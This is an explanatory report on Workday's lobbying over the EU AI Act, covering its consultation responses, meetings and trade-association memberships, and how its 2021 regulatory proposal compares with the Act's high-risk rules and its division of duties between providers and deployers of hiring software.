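# Workday's advocacy on the EU AI Act and international AI governance

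## Workday, the AI Act and how the company lobbies in Brussels

Workday, Inc. is an American company, founded in 2005, that sells cloud software for personnel management and finance to large organisations. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and sets strict requirements for AI that employers use to hire and manage people, a field in which Workday sells products. The company has tried to influence European AI policy since 2019, two years before the European Commission published a draft law. Most public information about this effort comes from Workday's own consultation responses, blog posts and yearly advocacy report, with a little more from public lobbying registers.

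### What Workday sells, and its stake in the Act

Workday's customers are mostly large employers. According to its January 2021 white paper, *Building Trust in AI and ML Through Principles, Practice, and Policy*, it had thousands of customers, with tens of millions of employees between them. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Workday (2021) said its customers included more than 45 percent of the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies. Nearly one in three US job openings goes through its software, according to Workday's *Driving public policy that fuels trusted innovation*. Revenue for fiscal year 2026 was about $9.5 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Workday, Inc*.

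Workday also has European customers. Workday (2026) named David Lloyd Clubs, Fugro and Kongsberg as users of a tool that helps employers comply with the EU's pay transparency directive. So European employment law brings Workday some business as well as some cost, and the AI Act could do the same.

The AI features that the 2021 white paper picked out were mild ones. One recommends training courses to workers on the basis of their skills and job role, and another flags odd entries in a company's accounts. Workday's *Trust by Design* deals with tools much closer to the decision to hire. It defends the company's AI recruiting products on the grounds that customers keep full control of hiring and that Workday does not train the tools on characteristics such as race, age or disability. Those are the vendor's own assurances. Workday has also been buying AI companies: Paradox, which makes a conversational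 agent, in 2025, and Sana, for which it paid $1.1 billion according to Techzine's *Workday is well prepared for the EU AI Act, who will follow?*

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, an approach that the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* calls "risk-based". The Act bans a few practices, such as systems that manipulate people's decisions. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet detailed requirements on matters such as documentation, logging and human oversight. Under a lighter set of rules, companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or with AI-generated content. Most other software has few or no new duties. Workday's *Navigating the EU AI Act* gives customers a slightly different list, with general-purpose AI as a separate category. General-purpose models are defined by their usefulness for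 many tasks rather than by their level of risk, so a hiring tool built on one can still be high-risk.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its point 4 covers employment. The Commission's draft already covered hiring, promotion, dismissal, task assignment and performance monitoring. The DGB, Germany's trade union confederation, thought this too narrow and wanted the list to include all AI meant for decisions about starting, running or ending an employment relationship. Workday has been more guarded, writing in a 2026 post, *While the EU AI Act Stalls, Workday Leads on Trusted, Compliant AI*, that hiring and recruiting technologies "may fall under Annex III".

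The Act also divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one in its work. When a retailer screens job applicants with a Workday tool, Workday is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Workday's guide says that the company is also a deployer, because it uses AI on its own staff and operations, and a "downstream provider", because it builds other firms' general-purpose models into its products. Workday therefore has three interests in the text. It must meet the provider's duties itself. Its customers must meet the deployer's duties, and might hesitate to switch on an AI feature that brings them legal work. It also needs information from the companies whose models it builds on. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments, has postponed the heaviest of these duties, which apply to high-risk systems.

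### From the expert group to the final negotiations

Jens-Henrik Jeppesen and Chandler Morse appear repeatedly in the record. Jeppesen works in Brussels as senior director of corporate affairs for Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia-Pacific and Japan, with colleagues in Dublin, London and Singapore. He has led Workday's AI policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa since he joined in 2020. Before that he ran the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy organisation, and earlier led government affairs teams at Intel and Dell. The OECD's profile page, *Jens-Henrik Jeppesen*, also lists him as a business member of its expert group on AI risk and accountability. Morse was Workday's vice president of public policy in 2023 and wrote most of its public commentary on the Act that year.

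Workday's first submission predates Jeppesen. In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, civil society and industry, to write voluntary ethics guidelines. Workday sent comments on the draft on 31 January 2019. The group published its guidelines that April and then worked on an assessment list, a set of questions organisations could use to check their own AI. Workday joined a small, in-depth pilot of the list and, by its own account, gave "granular feedback" based on real product features and controls. The pilot was a better opportunity to give input than a written consultation, since participants could show which questions a software company can answer about an actual product. The final list came out in July 2020.

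By then the Commission was preparing legislation. It set out its thinking in a White Paper in February 2020, and Workday responded on 14 June. The Commission then published an inception impact assessment, a short document that sketches the options for a law before it is drafted, and Workday submitted comments on 10 September. Workday says it also gave input on the European Parliament's reports on AI. In January 2021, three months before the draft law appeared, the company published Trustworthy by Design, its own proposal for how governments should regulate AI.

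The Commission presented its draft in April 2021. In a letter to NIST that August, Workday said it had "recently provided comments" on the draft and linked to them on Have Your Say, the Commission's portal for public feedback, where their reference is F2665233. Workday did not summarise the comments in the letter. It argued that because Europe's proposal was "certain to become law", the United States quickly needed its own agreed approach to AI risk if the two sides' approaches were to match.

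In 2023 the contacts moved closer to the negotiations. The Parliament adopted its amendments in June, and Jeppesen, in *The European Parliament votes on the EU AI Act*, called the vote an important milestone. Morse, in *EU AI Regulation*, was pleased that the amendments "reflect suggestions" for a more tailored definition of AI and a nuanced risk-based approach, but did not say whose suggestions they were. He hoped for "additional refinements".

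Days later, on 20 June, Morse sat on an AI panel with Ossian Smyth, an Irish minister, and Deirdre Clune, an Irish member of the European Parliament. On 22 June Workday met the cabinet, or private office, of Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. That meeting is on record because Henning (2023) requested the documents, in *Documents related to several meetings 22.-27.06*, and the Commission released Workday's request for the meeting and the minutes. The same minutes are among the files released under another request, *Vestager cabinet meetings on AI*, which is good evidence that AI was on the agenda. The cabinet also met Salesforce, another seller of business software, that day, and Salesforce followed up with written recommendations and a slide deck. The files that Henning obtained include no such follow-up from Workday.

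Parliament, Council and Commission then settled the final text in closed talks known as trilogues, and reached a deal in December 2023. Morse wrote afterwards that Workday's "involvement with trilogue negotiators resulted in suggestions" on transparency for foundation models, the large models that other companies build on. Morse did not claim in that sentence that anyone adopted the suggestions. The deal did require the makers of such models to give information to the companies that build on them. Workday wanted that, but so would any firm that builds on somebody else's model, so we cannot tell from the outcome whose arguments influenced the negotiators.

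Workday made a bolder claim in 2026, writing that since 2019 it had engaged with EU policymakers "to ensure the Act has a nuanced, risk-based approach". It also listed clearer high-risk scope, alignment with EU data protection law and practical logging rules among its causes. But the Commission's White Paper had already proposed a risk-based approach in February 2020, four months before Workday responded to it. Workday had sent comments to the expert group earlier, but those concerned voluntary guidelines. The company was certainly an early supporter of the risk-based approach, but it seems unlikely to have had much influence on the Commission's decision to adopt it.

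### Events and trade associations

Besides taking part in formal consultations and meetings, Workday hosts events. On 15 May 2025 it held a breakfast panel on AI, skills and the future of work at the Residence Palace, next door to the EU Council's headquarters. The main guest was Vanessa Debiais-Sainton, from the cabinet of Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for skills and jobs. Workday advertised the panel on the website of the European Internet Forum, of which it is a member, and took registrations through an address at AK Public Affairs, a consultancy. The advertised subject was skills policy rather than the AI Act, though any new EU law on AI at work would probably begin in Mînzatu's portfolio.

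Workday also belongs to associations that lobby for many companies at once. Its *Public Policy Advocacy Report*, which covers 2025, lists 25 trade associations and other membership bodies outside the United States. The three that matter most in Brussels are AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe; BusinessEurope, the federation of national employers' groups; and DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association. Workday is also a member of national technology associations in France, Sweden and Denmark, which can take the same arguments to their own governments.

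An association's positions do not always match those of every member, and Workday acknowledges in its report that it tries to "drive alignment" where views diverge on key issues. On AI at work, their views seem to differ little. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) urged the EU to avoid duplicative new legislation, above all a directive that member states might apply in different ways, and Workday asked in 2026 for no further layer of overlapping AI rules. Associations also publicise their members. AmCham EU's *Irish-made AI* (2026) promoted Workday's €175 million AI centre in Dublin, with its 200 or more specialised jobs, as a contribution to Europe's digital competitiveness. An investment of that size gets a company a hearing from ministers that a consultation response would not.

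### What the lobbying registers record

The EU Transparency Register is the obvious source on the size of Workday's Brussels operation, since companies use it to declare their annual lobbying costs and number of lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the campaign groups that build the LobbyFacts database from the register, warn that their database copies any errors in the original. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, points out that registration is not required by law and that there are no effective sanctions for bad data. Even an accurate entry would combine a company's EU lobbying on AI with its lobbying on other subjects, such as data flows and skills, in one total.

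Nearly all the detail in Workday's own report is about the United States, so it does not fill the gap. It links to four quarterly filings on federal lobbying, each with a cost estimate, and lists $100,000 each for the Democratic and Republican governors' associations. It also gives the portion of Workday's payments to American trade associations that went to lobbying or politics. This totals about $314,000, including $115,000 for BSA, the software industry's group. The report names AmCham EU, BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE but gives no amounts for them, probably because US tax law makes companies work out the lobbying share of their association dues, so only the American figures already exist. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Workday spends more on lobbying in Brussels directly or through others. According to the report, the chief legal officer and the chief corporate affairs officer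 approve policy positions and lobbying expenditure, and a board committee of independent directors reviews the report each year.

Records of meetings have a different weakness, because the rules on publishing them were widened too late to cover most of the AI Act negotiation. Until the end of 2024 the Commission published only the meetings of commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, around 400 people. It then extended the rule to about 1,500 officials, as Euronews (2025) reported. The rule therefore did not cover the heads of unit whose staff drafted the Act at any point in the negotiation. The European Parliament introduced a duty to publish meetings in July 2019 but widened it to its present scope only in November 2023, a month before the deal on the Act. If Workday met more people in those years than the records show, the missing meetings would be with people the rules did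 not yet cover.

Ireland, where Workday has long had research and development staff, runs a stricter system, and Workday's Irish company files returns under it. Only one of ten such returns, Lobbying.ie's *Workday Limited (Workday)*, names AI as the subject. It covers the panel of June 2023. Others cover a minister's visit to Workday's Dublin office, talks in California about talent and research, and an awards evening for local charities. Two more might bear on AI law, though neither states what was discussed. Lobbying.ie records a meeting with Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament, on the Parliament's premises. The other return records that Workday attended a meeting the American Chamber in Ireland arranged with "Minister Smyth and her department". Given the pronoun, this is probably Niamh Smyth, whom Hanover's *Ireland targets European AI leadership role* identifies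 as the minister of state responsible for AI.

The best recent test is the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the wider disclosure rules applied by then. Michael McNamara, another Irish member, steered it through the Parliament as rapporteur. MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026), an unofficial copy of the Parliament's data, lists 187 meetings that he declared between September 2024 and May 2026. The list includes Salesforce, IBM and Microsoft, but not Workday. AmCham EU appears once, on the Digital Omnibus, and DIGITALEUROPE twice, on data protection and on AI and competitiveness. This is consistent with Workday leaving much of its lobbying to its associations, though it could equally have gone to other members or to the Commission. The entries describe each meeting in only a few words, so they don't show whether either association raised hiring software.

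## Risk-based rules and the classification of hiring software as high-risk

Workday and the European Commission agreed early on that an AI law should set stricter requirements for riskier systems, but they differed on who should decide how risky a system is. Trustworthy by Design, Workday's January 2021 proposal, leaves that decision to the company that makes the system, at least at first. Lawmakers made the decision in advance in the AI Act by listing high-risk uses, including recruitment.

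### What Trustworthy by Design would have required

Under the proposal, every company that develops AI, even if only for its own use, would have to publish a "trustworthy AI policy" and comply with it. The policy would have to include the principles of fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for fundamental human rights. Workday wanted to leave most other details to each company, arguing that no single set of detailed rules could suit both a self-driving car and a restaurant recommendation.

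A team of the company's senior executives would answer for compliance, with one person ultimately responsible. A second team would write the internal rules, train staff, keep records and handle complaints. Employees could raise concerns without risk of reprisal, and customers and other outsiders would also have a way to raise them. A start-up could do all this with a few people.

The company would also have to carry out an impact assessment for each AI system it planned to put into use, with an exception for pure research. It would identify the risks to individuals and society, estimate their size and choose safeguards. This could be quick for a tool that suggests avatars to video game players, and would take much longer for one that helps a car detect obstacles. If other measures could not reasonably reduce a serious, foreseeable risk that remained, the company would have to add some form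 of human oversight. It would keep each assessment for the regulator to inspect, but publish only a summary of its method.

The rules on bias are the most relevant to hiring software. Companies would record where their training data came from and take reasonable steps to test whether the data leads to discriminatory results. They would also document how they looked for bias in each application and what they did about it, and would have to set up diverse development teams.

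Workday preferred enforcement by an administrative agency that could fine companies and order them to stop a practice. The model was privacy law, under which companies publish a privacy policy and a regulator can act if they break it. Workday pointed to the US Federal Trade Commission and Europe's data protection authorities as possible examples. In *Trustworthy-By-Design*, an article for a Brussels readership, Shaughnessy (2021) stressed on Workday's behalf that the requirements would be mandatory and that authorities would oversee them.

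### How the proposal differs from the Act

The Act's duties overlap a good deal with those in Workday's proposal. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) lists the Act's requirements for high-risk personnel tools: risk management, control of data quality and bias, human oversight, technical documentation and logging, transparency, and adequate accuracy and security. A company that followed Workday's proposal would already have met some of these requirements.

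The company might have done much less of this work for a hiring tool, however, because the depth of the work would depend on its own view of the risk. Workday wrote in a footnote that producers "would assess risk at first" and that more systematic methods would follow over time. Suppose two vendors sell nearly identical CV-ranking tools. Under Workday's proposal, one could grade its tool as risky and test it heavily while the other gave its tool a light review. The Act classifies both tools as high-risk, so both vendors must meet the same requirements.

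The Act also requires a conformity assessment before sale. Workday's proposal had no such step and would have involved the regulator afterwards. This difference matters less for employment systems, because the provider carries out the assessment itself. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirm that biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can currently need an outside assessor. Both designs therefore rely on the provider to check its own hiring tool, but the Act makes the provider check it against requirements fixed in law and sign a declaration that the tool meets them.

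The weakest part of Workday's design is that a company would write much of the standard by which the agency judges it. The mandatory elements set a minimum, but a company that promised little beyond them would have few further commitments to violate. Workday answered that customers would compare policies and reward the better ones. That could work for employers, who choose their software, but job applicants have no say in which software ranks them, so competition between vendors protects them only if employers happen to share their concerns. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties. The maximum for Workday would be about $285 million, based on its fiscal 2026 revenue.

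National authorities will supervise most hiring tools under the Act. Workday's preference on enforcement has changed since 2021. By May 2026, according to Techzine, it wanted a single, consistent enforcement mechanism through the EU AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

In some respects Workday's proposal went further than the Act. It required an impact assessment for every system in use, whereas the Act doesn't regulate most software. It also required diverse development teams, which the Act only encourages through voluntary codes. Finally, it required all AI developers to tell the public how they govern their work, a duty that would have applied to thousands of companies that have nothing to do with hiring, credit or policing.

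### Annex III, point 4 and its exceptions

Point 4(a) covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems intended for decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal. It also covers systems for allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. *AI Act*, the European Commission's main web page on the law, gives CV-sorting software as the example of a high-risk employment tool. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety uses.

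A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One sign of this is that it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished;
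- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

None of these exceptions is available to a system that profiles people, as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes in its analysis, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026). The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. Scoring a candidate involves this kind of evaluation, so the exceptions are useful mainly for tools that do not assess anyone.

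A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Under the Digital Omnibus, the database entry no longer has to include a short summary of the provider's grounds or a list of the member states where the system is available. Outsiders will be able to see which exception a provider has used, but not why it thinks the exception applies.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification, with worked examples, on 19 May 2026. In one example, a tool compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a ranked list, such as the top five candidates, which they may override. The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk, because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could rank candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities lower. The Act requires human control of high-risk systems, and having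 it does not take a ranking tool out of the category. This matters for Workday because it has given assurances that customers stay in control of hiring.

Targeted job advertising does not involve processing applications, but it is high-risk because it affects who finds out that a job exists. The Commission treats advertising tools as high-risk when they go beyond matching simple requirements, such as a professional accreditation or a location. Faegre Drinker considers this an expansive reading, because a tool can be high-risk even without profiling if it "meaningfully conditions access" to vacancies. Advertisements that only promote the employer, and not a particular vacancy, fall outside point 4.

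Interview scheduling is the clearest exemption, because a tool that compares calendars, proposes times and sends reminders performs a narrow procedural task. It remains exempt even if it records that a candidate needs a sign language interpreter, because it uses this information only to arrange the interview.

The European Commission also covers several other tools of the kind that personnel software companies sell:

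| Tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | It influences who gets an interview |
| Runs background checks and gives each applicant a risk score | High-risk | It profiles applicants, so no exception is available |
| Gives the most important shifts to workers with the best punctuality and ratings | High-risk | It allocates work by behaviour and affects pay |
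| Extracts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises applications without assessing them |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised records | Exempt | It examines only finished decisions |
| Gives employees feedback on voluntary training | Outside point 4 | It plays no part in appraisal or promotion |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Outside point 4 | It does not select anyone |

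The training example suggests that the course recommendations Workday highlighted in 2021 are not high-risk if the results are not used in appraisals. Under Workday's proposal, they would have needed an impact assessment.

Some of these distinctions are narrow. A database that files CVs for recruiters to search is exempt, but it becomes a ranking tool if a later version sorts the search results by suitability. The Commission is also inconsistent about the CV database, which it describes as a narrow procedural task while citing the paragraph of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks. Vendors therefore have some reason to ask for clearer guidance.

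### What Workday has said about the listing

Workday has often praised the Act's risk-based design. Whether it agrees that hiring software belongs on the high-risk list is much harder to establish.

Workday's 2021 white paper does not discuss whether hiring software should count as high-risk. Its examples of serious risk are autonomous vehicles and credit scores, although Workday described personnel management as one of its own two sectors. The Commission had already suggested in its White Paper of February 2020 that all recruitment AI should count as high-risk, and the World Employment Confederation-Europe was by then objecting to the idea.

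In June 2023, Morse welcomed the European Parliament's amendments partly because they would "maintain reasonable requirements for AI use cases". That December, after the political deal, he called the Act's objectives sensible and wrote that many of its requirements matched Workday's ethical principles. He did not mention the employment entry in Annex III in either comment.

Workday comes closer in its 2026 post, where it says it has mapped its internal risk reviews to the Annex III categories, which include hiring. Workday accepts that the law applies but doesn't say whether it thinks the law is right. It also claims to have "clarified the high-risk scope" of the Act. This most likely refers to the exceptions in Article 6(3), because Parliament and the Council added them to the Commission's 2021 draft during the negotiations. But Workday doesn't say what wording it asked for or whether anyone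 used it. It also asks for "better guidance" on high-risk classification, so by its own account the scope is still not clear enough.

Workday's advocacy in the United States is better evidence of its preferences. In a June 2023 policy paper, Workday (2023) called a Californian bill, AB 331, "a promising benchmark" for AI regulation and approved of its focus on tools that are the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. It also noted that New York City's law on hiring tools takes a similar approach, covering tools that overrule or outweigh a human's decision. A CV-ranking tool whose results a recruiter reads, questions and sometimes ignores might well fall outside such a test, but the Commission's test would cover it because material influence on the outcome is enough. Workday was addressing American lawmakers and did not ask the EU to adopt the Californian wording, but it recommended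 this narrower scope in the same month that it praised the Parliament's amendments.

None of these documents endorses or opposes the employment listing. Opposing it would look bad to customers who worry about discrimination, and endorsing it would be awkward if Workday later wanted to argue that one of its products is exempt.

### The unions' objections

Trade unions thought the Commission's draft was too weak, and one of their main complaints was that vendors would assess their own products. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents national union organisations in Brussels, argued that such assessments would not be neutral enough to properly evaluate an AI system's effects on workers. In *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, it said that, at the very least, an authorised third party should assess all employment systems. It also wanted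 to keep workplace AI out of regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies can test new systems. Kelly-Lyth's academic analysis of the draft, *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management*, likewise named the lack of external supervision as a key concern.

The unions lost on this point, and the final Act kept self-assessment for employment. They could still get outside assessment without a new law, because Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend it to the other uses in Annex III, including employment.

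The DGB did somewhat better on scope. It wanted the list to cover the whole employment relationship, and the final text added decisions that affect the "terms" of that relationship. The Commission now uses this wording to cover a ride-hailing platform that adjusts drivers' pay according to their ratings. But lawmakers also narrowed the entry on task allocation to systems that assign work based on individual behaviour or traits.

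Some employers' groups objected that the classification was too broad. The World Employment Confederation-Europe, which represents private employment agencies, told the Commission that a high-risk label for all recruitment AI was "insufficiently substantiated and specific". It argued that existing rules already dealt with AI in personnel services. It was responding to the 2020 White Paper, so it did not address the unions' point about who should check a system once the law classifies it as high-risk.

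Workday has not answered that point directly either. It says that its AI management system is certified to ISO 42001, an international standard, and that an independent party has verified its alignment with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. This is more outside scrutiny than the Act requires of a hiring tool's provider. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI in general, not whether a particular ranking tool is fair, which is what the ETUC wanted a third party to examine. The ETUC's objection still stands, since the Act is strict about which hiring tools count as high-risk but rather lenient about who checks them.

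### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties for employment systems apply from 2 December 2027. Many earlier articles give 2 August 2026, which was correct until the Digital Omnibus changed it. The European Union published the Omnibus in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment among the postponed uses. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, and many of its other rules started then.

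Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. Companies can use harmonised standards to show that they comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates. The recitals of the Omnibus also cite member states' slow progress in setting up national authorities.

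Workday supported the delay, or at least the reason for it, saying in its 2026 post that it backed "workable timelines aligning with the availability of necessary technical standards". Under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and Council removed that condition and kept 2 December 2027 as the start date. Workday's customers therefore know when the duties begin, but they will have to comply from then even if the remaining standards don't exist.

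Workday has little reason to worry about the delay. It says it already operates to an "EU AI Act-ready standard", and Morse told Techzine that readiness is one of the "rare ways to differentiate yourself" from competitors. The delay gives the company more time to market that advantage before its competitors have to comply.

The Omnibus kept hiring software on the high-risk list. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only gained time. Morgan Lewis similarly told employers that the delay gives them extra time to prepare and is "not a reprieve".

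The delay could last much longer for products already on sale. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, one sale before that date is enough to cover later sales of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. Cloud software changes often, so Workday and its competitors will have to decide which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

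## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

The AI Act requires documentation, testing and explanation for hiring tools it classifies as high-risk. It gives different duties to the company that builds a tool and the employer that uses it, an approach Workday has advocated since 2021. But the Act requires more of employers, who are Workday's customers, than Workday first proposed.

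### Workday's argument in 2021

*Building Trust in AI and ML*, the Workday white paper that contains Trustworthy by Design, bases its argument on what each side controls. The deployer often decides how to configure a system and what to use it for, and usually deals directly with the people affected. A job applicant, for example, knows the retailer that is hiring but may never have heard of Workday. The deployer should therefore inform the applicant, because a producer (Workday's word for a developer) can only describe its product in general terms.

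To help the deployer do this, the producer would supply instructions, state the system's purpose and known limits, specify any human oversight required and provide model notices to pass on. For riskier systems, it might add a broad description of the system's logic and information on its accuracy. Workday wanted producers to have some freedom in how they provided this information, for example by putting it in contracts.

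Workday also wanted to limit the producer's responsibility for what customers do. It argued that producers have a limited ability to monitor their customers, and that the law should not give them an enforcement role "better suited to regulators". It proposed that the producer identify foreseeable misuses that carried materially greater risks and forbid them by contract.

That would leave regulators to supervise deployers, but Workday doubted that they needed new general rules to do so. Existing laws already let people sue many deployers for harmful uses of AI. Workday thought "further experience" was needed before lawmakers added more laws, at least outside specific sectors.

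Workday wrote that people should "always be notified" when AI is the basis for a meaningful decision about them. It said the notice should come before the decision and generally explain which factors the system considers and how it weighs them. But the detailed duties in the proposal fell on producers, so a deployer could ignore a producer's model notice without breaking any rule that Workday had clearly proposed.

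### How Workday's position changed

Workday filled part of this gap in its August 2021 comments to NIST. It summarised the white paper as calling on deployers to inform people and tell them about recourse, "such as the ability to appeal decisions to a person", although the white paper does not mention appeals. But NIST was preparing voluntary guidance, so the stronger wording would not have bound any of Workday's customers.

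By 2023 Workday was asking for legal duties for both developers and deployers. *Towards Trusted Innovation*, its policy paper for American lawmakers that year, recommended "role-based obligations". Developers know how a tool works but may not see their customers' data or control their settings, while deployers control how it is used but typically not how it is designed.

The main change was to impact assessments. The 2021 paper mentioned assessments by those "developing and deploying" AI in one sentence, but its detailed requirement applied only to developers. In 2023 Workday recommended assessments that both the developer and the deployer of a high-risk tool could carry out. It called them practical because they did not depend on unfinished technical standards.

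Workday opposed early requirements for third-party audits for a related reason: auditors had no agreed criteria to audit against and no binding professional standards. This was a fair description of the field in 2023, although the argument also favoured checks that companies carry out themselves. The argument, which was about American law, is the closest Workday has come to answering the European unions' demand for outside assessment.

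The most detailed version, from August 2026, is *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026). It updates a 2023 guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit policy organisation where Gray and Rice work. Experts from Workday, LinkedIn, Dayforce and UKG contributed. Under the updated guide, deployers should assess a system for their own workforce, train recruiters, monitor the results and correct adverse effects where appropriate. Before an evaluation begins, they should tell applicants that they are using AI, what it does, what data it uses and how it affects the decision. They should also disclose any use that departs from the developer's instructions.

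Gray and Rice want both developers and employers to test for bias, because neither can do all the testing alone. Contracts often bar developers from using customers' data, so they generally test on public, aggregated or synthetic data. Only the employer can easily test a tool on its own applicants, and the guide suggests that a developer could give the employer "test access" to do so.

The guide also covers cases where the developer has direct contact with applicants, which Workday's 2021 paper treated as unusual. If a developer hosts an AI interview on its own platform, it should build a notice into the screen, and the employer should tell candidates beforehand that AI will interview them. This may matter more to Workday now that it owns Paradox and its conversational agent.

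Workday has thus gone from doubting the need for general rules on deployers to endorsing a long list of tasks for them. The list is voluntary, though, and software vendors helped write it. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework* describes the participating companies as "leading HR, payroll, and employment software developers" and names no trade union or employers' association. Workday's *Putting Trust First* recommends the guide to policymakers as a way to "target accountability where operational control lives". That would put much of the accountability on customers when they configure the software themselves.

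### What the Act requires of each side

Articles 9 to 17 of the AI Act contain the main duties for providers of high-risk systems, including risk management, bias checks, logging, human oversight and a quality management system. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. These duties are close to Workday's 2021 list, except that providers do not have to write model notices.

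Providers have more responsibility for misuse than Workday proposed. Article 9 requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible. A contractual ban on a dangerous use would not be enough if a design change could prevent the harm. Article 17 also requires providers to have a system for monitoring performance after sale, though they don't have to police their customers.

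Article 26 sets binding rules for deployers. An employer that uses a high-risk tool must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
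- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

Deployers that break these rules face the same maximum fine as providers. In December 2023, Morse wrote that the Act would "mandate" requirements for technology providers and "encourage the responsible use" of their tools by organisations. "Encourage" is too weak a word for Article 26, which is legally binding on employers.

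Workday had suggested waiting for further experience, but the Commission's draft of April 2021, published three months after the white paper, already contained binding duties for deployers, which it called "users". In its June 2023 amendments, the Parliament added a duty to tell people about the use of AI and a right to an explanation. Morse welcomed the amendments in general terms but did not mention either addition.

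The Act's impact assessment requirements for employers are less demanding than those Workday's 2023 paper recommended to American lawmakers. Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess effects on fundamental rights. Most private employers do not have to do this, although data protection law will often require them to assess the risks to personal data.

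Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that used a Workday assistant meant for questions about holiday allowances to score job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the provider's duties. Workday would normally have to give the employer information and technical help, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The restrictions on use that Workday proposed in 2021 would therefore also protect the vendor.

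Choosing among ordinary settings does not make an employer a provider. A modification is substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A vendor that assesses a wide range of settings before sale therefore keeps more of the responsibility, and its customers can configure the tool with less legal risk.

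### An example: a rejected applicant asks why

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply, a retailer uses a Workday tool to rank 400 applicants for a job. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications and rejects the rest, and the applicant ranked 212th asks why.

| Task | Workday's January 2021 proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Workday records its data sources, tests and impact assessment | Workday writes the technical documentation and builds in logging; the retailer keeps the logs it controls |
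| Test | Workday tests for bias, and again if the risks change | Workday tests the tool before sale and monitors it afterwards; the retailer checks its input data and monitors use |
| Oversee | Workday tells the retailer what human control is needed | Workday builds in the means of control; the retailer assigns trained people to use them |
| Inform | The retailer tells applicants, using Workday's model notice, but has no clear legal duty to do so | The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the tool |
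| Answer | Nobody has to explain the individual rejection | The retailer must explain it if the applicant asks |

The applicant might learn more before the decision under Workday's proposal, because the notice would generally cover the factors and their weight. Article 26 requires the retailer to disclose only that the applicant is subject to a high-risk system. The Act offers much stronger protection after the decision, when Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would have a good case for using it.

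The retailer can easily explain the tool's role. The tool compared the application with the job description and ranked it 212th, and nobody read applications ranked below 20th. Explaining why the application ranked 212th may be harder. Article 13 requires Workday to describe any technical features that help to explain the system's output, but only "where applicable", so the retailer's answer depends partly on which of these features Workday has built.

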